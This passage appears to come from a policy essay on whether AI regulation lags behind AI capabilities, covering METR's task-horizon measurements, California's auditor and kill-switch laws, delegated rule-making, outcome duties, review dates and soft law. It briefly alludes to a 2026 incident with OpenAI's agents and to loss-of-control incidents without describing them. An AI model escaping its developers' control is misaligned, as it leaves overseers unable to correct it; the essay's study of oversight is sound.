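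METR published a new version of its test on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is a fair summary. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 came closer than models from a year earlier.

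A 23-fold increase in horizon therefore doesn't make a model 23 times as capable in general, or 23 times as dangerous. But breaking into other people's systems can be a long computer task with a clear test of success, and it is one of the hazards the new laws are meant to address.

### Is the law really too slow?

The simple story, in which technology races ahead while the law stands still, leaves out several things.

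Existing law often applies to a new technology from the first day. The AI Now Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission has said its powers over unfair and deceptive practices cover AI, and that the FDA already deals with AI in medical devices. Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 EU privacy law to order a temporary halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data four months after the service opened. The export controls on Anthropic's models and California's lawsuit against OpenAI also relied on older laws.

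But most of these older laws apply after something has gone wrong, and none gives an outside auditor a regular right to see a closed model before then. They also leave it largely to the company to decide whether to make the kind of report that would have helped in July. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), which strongly favours the governor, notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

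Delay can also give lawmakers time to learn. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft of its AI Act within a year, its new law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models just as ChatGPT appeared. California acted fairly early, and its 2025 definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the most important incident of 2026. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for advice on a wider definition that would include such incidents.

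However, waiting is useful only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. The public learned little about OpenAI's agents between the first warnings in May and the company's announcement in July. Waiting is also a bad strategy for irreversible harms, so the law review article's record of regulators catching up gives limited comfort about the worst AI risks.

Some inaction is a political choice. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with compulsory audits, which California could have had years before Illinois. Verma and colleagues report that President Trump signed an order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, revoking federal AI policies that he saw as barriers to innovation. They also note that China's rules for generative AI services, which include security assessments and government inspections, took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.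 China moved quickly partly because it had no independent parliament or courts to satisfy, and its rules also serve to control what people can read, so few democracies would want to copy the method. But its example shows that the technology alone doesn't make a five-year wait necessary.

American legislators have plenty of draft laws too. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, 24 per cent more than the year before.

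California's timetable for auditors is the clearest evidence that some of the lag is avoidable. Newsom signed the two laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later he issued an executive order bringing their preparatory deadlines forward. He said the order moved oversight of auditors up "by a full year" (The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*). If an agency can do the work a year sooner, the original deadlines were later than necessary.

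However, the order changed less than the announcement suggests. Mondaq still gives 1 January 2029 as the start of the ban on unregistered auditors. The state also has yet to meet the new deadlines, and the FDA's experience with food tracing shows that legal deadlines can be unreliable.

AI policy does lag behind the technology, but the technology's speed explains only part of the lag. Legislators could shorten some of the delay now, especially the time between passing a law and applying it. The delay that comes from not knowing what to require is much harder to remove.

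### Four ways to shorten the lag

Under delegated rule-making, a legislature passes a short law and lets an agency fill in the details, so it doesn't have to vote again each time the technology changes. The agency still has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. The AI Now Institute warns that this approach has become riskier in the United States since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An AI law has to be somewhat open-ended to stay current, so companies would have plenty of agency interpretations to challenge. The institute advises Congress to state explicitly that the agency may interpret the unclear terms.

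Delegation also shifts delay to the agency as much as it reduces it. Congress delegated the food-tracing rule to the FDA, which took almost twelve years to finish it. A deadline with a consequence might work better, such as a default rule that applies automatically if the agency is late. The EU did roughly the reverse when it postponed the duty because its standards bodies were late.

Fast-track procedures exist, but they suit minor rules. Marchant and colleagues' book describes one that lets an agency put a rule into effect without the usual round of comments. A single objection forces the agency to withdraw the rule, and an AI company would object to a demanding one.

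Legislators can also require developers to achieve an outcome instead of using a particular method. A duty to keep untrained people from getting useful help with a biological weapon will last as long as the danger does, whereas a requirement to use a particular filter will be out of date within months. Under the FDA's food rules, for example, a company chooses its own methods but must control the hazards that a competent person would control.

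Marchant and colleagues' book draws on experience in financial regulation to describe weaknesses of outcome duties. Companies complain that they can't tell what will satisfy the regulator. The regulator needs more information from the companies than it would to enforce a checklist, which is a serious drawback with closed models. Guidance also piles up over the years until the broad principle works like a detailed rule. An outcome can also be defined too narrowly, as in California's incident law, which covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

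Review dates are a third remedy. A law can expire after a set time unless the legislature renews it, or it can require regular reviews. This would suit numbers that become outdated, such as the computing-power thresholds in the EU and California laws, because developers can increasingly get the same ability from less computing. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Ziosi and others expect California's first choices about its safety law to shape its approach for years, which is a reason to schedule a review of those choices now. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update some of the law's definitions, but any change still requires the legislature to act.

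Legislatures often renew expiring laws without much thought. An expiry date also lets opponents end a good rule by doing nothing, so a compulsory review is probably safer than automatic expiry. Even with yearly reviews, the task horizon would grow eightfold between them at the faster rate. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and have outsiders evaluate the models themselves every four months, which is about how long the horizon takes to double at that rate. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version.

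The fastest remedy is to let auditors write the detailed standards, as accountants' professional bodies do for many of theirs. Such bodies can revise a test without going through a legislature. Marchant favours such measures, which lawyers call soft law because courts do not directly enforce them. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls that some people insisted around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

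Private agreements on AI have been quick. Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit outside evaluators, and METR's team had started work by 15 October. But Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. The successful ones had some outside pressure behind them. Leading journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that ignores the field's standards. A law that required an audit but let a supervised professional body update the tests would supply similar pressure.

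Auditors can fall behind as well. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in February 2026, and METR published its longer test nine months later, in November. Every legislature in the table took much longer, but at a four-month doubling time the horizon grows almost fivefold in nine months.

Longer tests also take a lot of skilled work to build. If METR had three people complete each of 20 new 360-hour tasks to time them, that would take 21,600 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

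Evaluators work on the developers' schedule. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access, tested the model on five tasks, and called the result preliminary.

Money alone won't fix this, because auditors need the same rare skills as the developers. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. Each time developers create a new speciality, auditors have to hire for it too.
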